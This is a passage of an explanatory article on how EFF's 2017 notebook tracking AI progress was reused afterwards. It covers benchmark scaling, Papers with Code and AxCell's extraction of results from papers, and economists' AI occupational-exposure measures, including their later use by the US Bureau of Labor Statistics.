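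The units depend on the choice of curve, however. Going from 27% to 50% on WinoGrande counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, because the researchers chose this S-curve for every benchmark. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that other curves can fit the data just as well and would change the distances between models. He compares the scale to IQ, where the gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 only by convention. The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances, and Lewis concedes the broad trend would look similar with a different curve.

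Lewis's more serious worry is that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. The fitted trend speeds up in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared shortly afterwards, but many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning also appeared around the time of the change. Lewis suspects that the new tests exaggerated the acceleration, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

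The choice of benchmarks also affects the common scale. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in the fit, so entering 57 Atari games separately would make the scale largely a measure of skill at Atari.

The method could not have fixed the notebook's comparisons, because it requires results from the same systems on several tests, and in 2017 a chess program could not classify ImageNet images or translate French. LAMBADA, a word-guessing test, seems to be the only benchmark in both collections.

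### What became of the unsolved tasks

Atari and SQuAD did not remain open challenges for long. Google's language model BERT passed the human F1 score on SQuAD in 2018. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human baseline in all 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and the nine other games that were unsolved in the notebook. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes neither benchmark among its 38, and Epoch AI favours tests for it that models have not yet saturated.

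Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from a description "presently a very unsolved problem". Their main test for it was Card2Code, in which a system reads the text of a trading card and writes the code to make the card work in a game. Researchers now use much larger tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a software task must take people before a model fails at it half the time. Lewis puts the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, but cautions that these tasks are tidier than most real work.

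Progress on the metric for solving all the other solved problems with one system is harder to judge. One model can now write code, answer science questions and interpret videos. The common scale includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks, a condition few systems would have met in 2017. But the 38 benchmarks do not include chess, Go or any Atari game, so good scores on them do not show that one model could solve all the notebook's solved problems.

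## Who used the data and categories afterwards

Other projects were using the notebook's data within six months of its launch. Some copied its scores or graphs. A group of economists used the data to estimate which jobs AI would affect, and kept the notebook's categories after they stopped using its scores.

### The AI Index and the malicious-use report

Stanford's AI Index, a broader tracker that appeared in November 2017, was one of the first users. Stanford University's *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* lists EFF among about a dozen data suppliers but does not match suppliers to charts. EFF most likely contributed to the charts on speech recognition, question answering and computer vision, since its notebook had long tables for all three.

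EFF's data could have served only part of the Index, because the notebook had only measures of technical performance. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the Index had both "how good" measures of this kind and "how much" measures, such as conference attendance and investment in startups.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a widely discussed report on security, also reprinted the ImageNet graph from the EFF notebook, as retrieved on 25 August 2017. It used the graph to show that the best systems had gone from classifying about 70% of images correctly to 98%, passing a human benchmark of 95%. Brundage and colleagues were interested in what else such systems could do. For instance, software that recognises a target's face could become part of an autonomous weapon.

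Brundage and colleagues also warned against reading too much into fast progress on popular tasks, because researchers often choose tractable tasks. The same caution applies to the notebook, which mostly recorded results on benchmarks researchers had already chosen to work on.

The reprint is weak evidence that the project had found new readers, because at least four of the report's 26 authors already had ties to the project. They were Eckersley, Owain Evans, who had contributed to the notebook, and Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had supplied some of its data.

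### Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a website that connected machine learning papers to their code and ranked published results on leaderboards. Its developers wrote a program called sota-extractor to combine existing collections of results. The program included a separate scraper for EFF's notebook, and the developers credited EFF in the documentation. Ecosyste.ms' *The SOTA extractor pipeline* dates the program's repository to 7 December 2018, nearly a year after EFF's updates ended.

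In the Papers with Code format, a task has datasets, and each dataset has a table of results. Each row gives a model's name, its scores, and the title and date of the paper. These levels correspond roughly to the notebook's problems, metrics and measurements. However, the notebook treated the F1 and exact-match scores on SQuAD as separate metrics, while the Papers with Code format could hold both in one row.

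The format had no field for the notebook's tags, target scores or "solved" labels, so a conversion could keep the scores but would lose most of what Eckersley and Nasser had added about what the scores meant.

EFF's licence allowed this kind of reuse. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) released *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the material, even commercially, if they give credit and release their adaptation under the same terms. Papers with Code acknowledged that some of its data came from the sources in sota-extractor, and released all its data under a share-alike licence.

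EFF's licence did not necessarily force the choice. At least two of the other sources had share-alike licences, and Eckersley and Nasser noted that much of the notebook was "uncopyrightable data". Anyone can repeat that AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, but copyright can apply to EFF's explanation of the test.

### Extracting results automatically

Merging old tables could not keep a leaderboard current. In 2019 alone, researchers posted more than 33,000 machine learning papers on the preprint site arXiv. The notebook had listed extracting results from papers as a problem for AI to solve, and Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020) built a system to do it, which they described in *AxCell*. The notebook's entry probably did not prompt their work, since several of them worked on Papers with Code and needed results for its leaderboards.

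AxCell starts from a paper's source file and works in stages:

1. It sorts the tables into those with the paper's main results, those comparing variants of the paper's own method, and those with no relevant results.
2. It labels each cell in the relevant tables as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a cited model or something else, with the help of passages that mention the cell's contents.
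3. For each number, it looks for evidence of the right leaderboard. If "SST-2" appears in the caption, for example, the number may be a result on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a test of whether a program can tell positive from negative text.
4. It discards doubtful matches and results for cited models, then keeps the paper's best score on each leaderboard.

A complete record for the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 would be "image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 0.844". All four parts have to be right.

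On a collection of language-processing papers, AxCell scored 25.8 out of 100 for complete records, compared with 7.5 for the best earlier system. The score combines the share of extracted records that are correct with the share of true records that are found. On a larger set of Papers with Code leaderboards, 37.4% of the records AxCell extracted were correct, and it found 23.2% of the records it should have. This was good enough for suggesting entries to human reviewers, which is how the website used it, but far too unreliable for use without review.

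The scores themselves were the hardest part to extract. AxCell reached 61.9 on the language-processing papers when it had to identify only the task, dataset and metric. *Automated Mining of Leaderboards for Empirical AI Research* (Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer, 2021) later reported 93.0 on a different collection, also without extracting the scores. It lists EFF's project among the well-known leaderboard initiatives, alongside Papers with Code.

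In February 2023, AI Impacts' *AI performance trends* still listed only two sources for results on specific benchmarks, Papers with Code and EFF. Katja Grace, whose own data had gone into the notebook, was the last person to edit the page. EFF's collection had been out of date for five years, so its inclusion suggests that there were few general collections.

Papers with Code then closed as well. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Codesota presents itself as a successor, so it has a reason to stress the loss, but users also reported on 26 July that the site had begun redirecting them elsewhere, apparently without warning. Meta does not seem to have explained the decision publicly. A copy of the site's data from the end of July is still available.

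Niels Rogge, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in 2026 that he was reviving the site, using AI agents to read papers and generate leaderboards. For now he verifies the results himself.

### Linking AI progress to jobs

Eckersley had said the data might inform debates such as the one over automation and jobs. Edward Felten of Princeton, with Manav Raj and Robert Seamans of New York University's business school, soon tried to use it that way. In *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, a draft from December 2017, they took sixteen categories of AI from EFF and calculated a rate of progress for each.

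They put each metric on a suitable scale, measured progress using a logarithm of the error rate, and then combined the metrics in each category, such as the eight for image recognition. The same improvement can look much faster when measured by error than by accuracy.

The researchers set progress to zero for categories where EFF had little or no data. This is a serious weakness, because an empty entry in the notebook is not evidence that AI had stopped improving.

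The researchers then connected the categories to occupations using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates how much each occupation requires each of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Computer science PhD students helped estimate which abilities each kind of AI would affect. The researchers scored each occupation by how fast the relevant AI was improving and how much the job relied on those abilities.

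Felten, Raj and Seamans applied the method to progress between 2010 and 2015 in the published version, *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018). They checked their results against the occupational descriptions that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to revise, reasoning that a job's description would be more likely to need an update if AI had changed the job.

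The draft gives some support for this. Three of the ten most affected occupations were due for new definitions, compared with none of the ten least affected. Across all occupations, however, the correlation was only 0.0735, which was statistically significant but accounts for about 0.5% of the variation. The scores had no significant correlation with changes in employment from 2010 to 2016 and a negative correlation (−0.168) with wages. Felten and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into these early results.

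### The AI Occupational Exposure measure

In 2021, Felten, Raj and Seamans published a revised measure called AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE). "Exposure" means that AI is related to the abilities a job requires. The measure does not show whether AI will replace workers or help them. Their 2023 paper, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, explains the calculation.

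The measure uses ten applications of AI from EFF. Two are kinds of game (abstract strategy games and real-time video games), and three involve images (recognising them, generating them and answering questions about them). Four involve language, namely reading comprehension, language modelling, translation and speech recognition. The last is instrumental track recognition, or picking out music without vocals. Survey respondents, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, rated how closely each application was related to each of the 52 abilities. The first formula adds up the ratings for ability *j*:

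A_j = Σ_i α_i x_ij

Here x_ij is the rating that connects application *i* to ability *j*, and α_i is the weight of the application. The second formula averages these totals for occupation *k*, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in the job:

AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

L is the ability's prevalence in the occupation, taken from O*NET's rating of the level required, and I is its importance. The researchers scale L and I so that both count equally.

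Suppose there were only two applications and two abilities, with these invented numbers:

| | Oral comprehension | Arm-hand steadiness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for speech recognition | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rating for image recognition | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total exposure of the ability (A) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Telemarketer's weight (L × I) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Carpenter's weight (L × I) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The telemarketer's exposure is (1.0 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The carpenter's is (1.0 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.36. The telemarketer is more exposed because the job depends mostly on listening, which is closely related to speech recognition in this example.

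Neither the example nor the 2021 measure contains benchmark scores. The 2021 measure sets α to 1 for every application, which removes the progress rates used in the 2018 version. EFF's results may have influenced which applications the researchers chose, but doubling the error rate on ImageNet would not have changed any occupation's score.

Equal weights also gave some minor categories a surprising amount of influence. Instrumental track recognition was included because of one volunteer's research, Yann Bayle's SATIN test, but it makes up a tenth of the economists' measure of AI, the same share as translation or language modelling. Its effect on a particular job still depends on the survey ratings.

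The 2023 paper adapted the measure to ChatGPT by setting α to 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine applications. Telemarketers then ranked as the most exposed occupation, followed by university teachers of English and foreign languages. Felten and colleagues wrote that EFF "collects and maintains" the statistics, though the updates had stopped more than five years earlier. The mistake did not affect their calculation, which used none of the statistics.

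The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, so removing nine of EFF's ten applications made little difference to the overall ranking. This suggests that the abilities a job requires matter far more than the list of applications. The top of the ranking changed more, with only four occupations in both top-20 lists. In the 2017 draft, which used the students' matrix instead of the survey, the most affected occupations differed greatly depending on whether the researchers simulated progress in image recognition, speech recognition or video games.

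### Use by the Bureau of Labor Statistics

BLS now uses the 2021 measure, AIOE, in information for people planning their careers. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, last updated in August 2026, sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS combined five sources. Three, including AIOE, are theoretical, and the other two estimate exposure from how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

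For each source, BLS ranks the occupations by percentile. It takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. An algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. If a job's theoretical ranks were 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, the median would be 0.70, and raising the top rank to 0.99 would not change it.

The two theoretical measures other than AIOE both use a framework by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. When those two measures agree closely, AIOE can move the median very little. But AIOE is the only theoretical source that does not depend on that framework, so it adds somewhat independent information.

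BLS warns that the categories are not forecasts of job losses or wages, and that the theoretical sources reflect AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023. AIOE's list of applications is older, having begun as headings in EFF's 2017 notebook. That list now plays a small part in official career information, though BLS took no scores from EFF.

### Criticisms and alternatives

In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021), Tolan, Pesole and colleagues objected that Felten and colleagues' 2018 method relied on too limited a set of benchmarks from EFF, and that its linear trends were not comparable because progress on a benchmark can jump suddenly after a breakthrough. Only the first objection applies to Felten and colleagues' 2021 measure, which did not use trends.

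Tolan and colleagues instead used 328 benchmarks and measured research intensity, or how active researchers were in each area. They connected the benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 59 types of work task. A program that plays Go well, for instance, needs planning and memory, which many jobs also require. They found that AI research was very active in visual and auditory processing, which are linked to tasks that take up relatively little labour in advanced economies.

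Research intensity avoids having to compare a gain in chess with a gain in translation, but it measures effort instead of success. Tolan and colleagues acknowledged that breakthroughs do not always come where researchers work hardest and that some busy areas may be dead ends. Their sources also included Papers with Code, so a few of EFF's entries may have reached them indirectly.

*Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) went back to measuring progress, which the 2021 measure had stopped doing. It links trends on benchmarks for language, reasoning, vision and combinations of these to the same 52 abilities, so that researchers can track exposure as AI improves. This brings back the problem of deciding how much a point on one benchmark is worth compared with a point on another.

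Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) question in *Who Counts as Exposed?* whether better data could settle who is exposed to AI. They had seven AI models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. They compared the results with those of Eloundou and colleagues, whose method gives full credit to tasks that AI can speed up directly and half credit to tasks for which it would need extra software or the ability to interpret images.

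The results depended heavily on the amount of partial credit. If AI can directly speed up 20% of the work in a job and could speed up another 40% with software that does not exist yet, the job is 20% exposed when the second share gets no credit, 40% with half credit and 60% with full credit. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their index to match observed use of Claude, it counted fewer exposed workers than the older measure at half credit, but more when only direct exposure counted. They argue that no data can determine the right amount of credit.

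Mouchel and colleagues' tests do not directly show that AIOE is wrong, because AIOE rates abilities and has no category for unbuilt software. But AIOE makes a similar choice by weighting AI applications equally, and nothing in the survey shows that instrumental track recognition should count as much as translation. Mouchel and colleagues want such indices to report results under alternative choices and to be re-estimated as AI changes. The 2023 version of AIOE reported some results under alternative choices, but it reused the old survey.

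### Similar trackers without a documented link

Sota-extractor and the work of Felten and colleagues both credit EFF as a source. There does not seem to be similar evidence for Epoch AI's common scale or most of the other trackers that collect benchmark scores, so it would be wrong to say they derive from the notebook. Gulati's measure looks much like the 2018 method with newer benchmarks, but this does not show that it used any of EFF's data.

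A shared structure is particularly weak evidence of reuse, because anyone who collects AI results needs to record the task, the test, the system, the score and the date. The notebook merged eight earlier collections, and Papers with Code imported several others besides EFF's. Even a score that appears in both the notebook and a later tracker may have been copied into each separately from the same paper.
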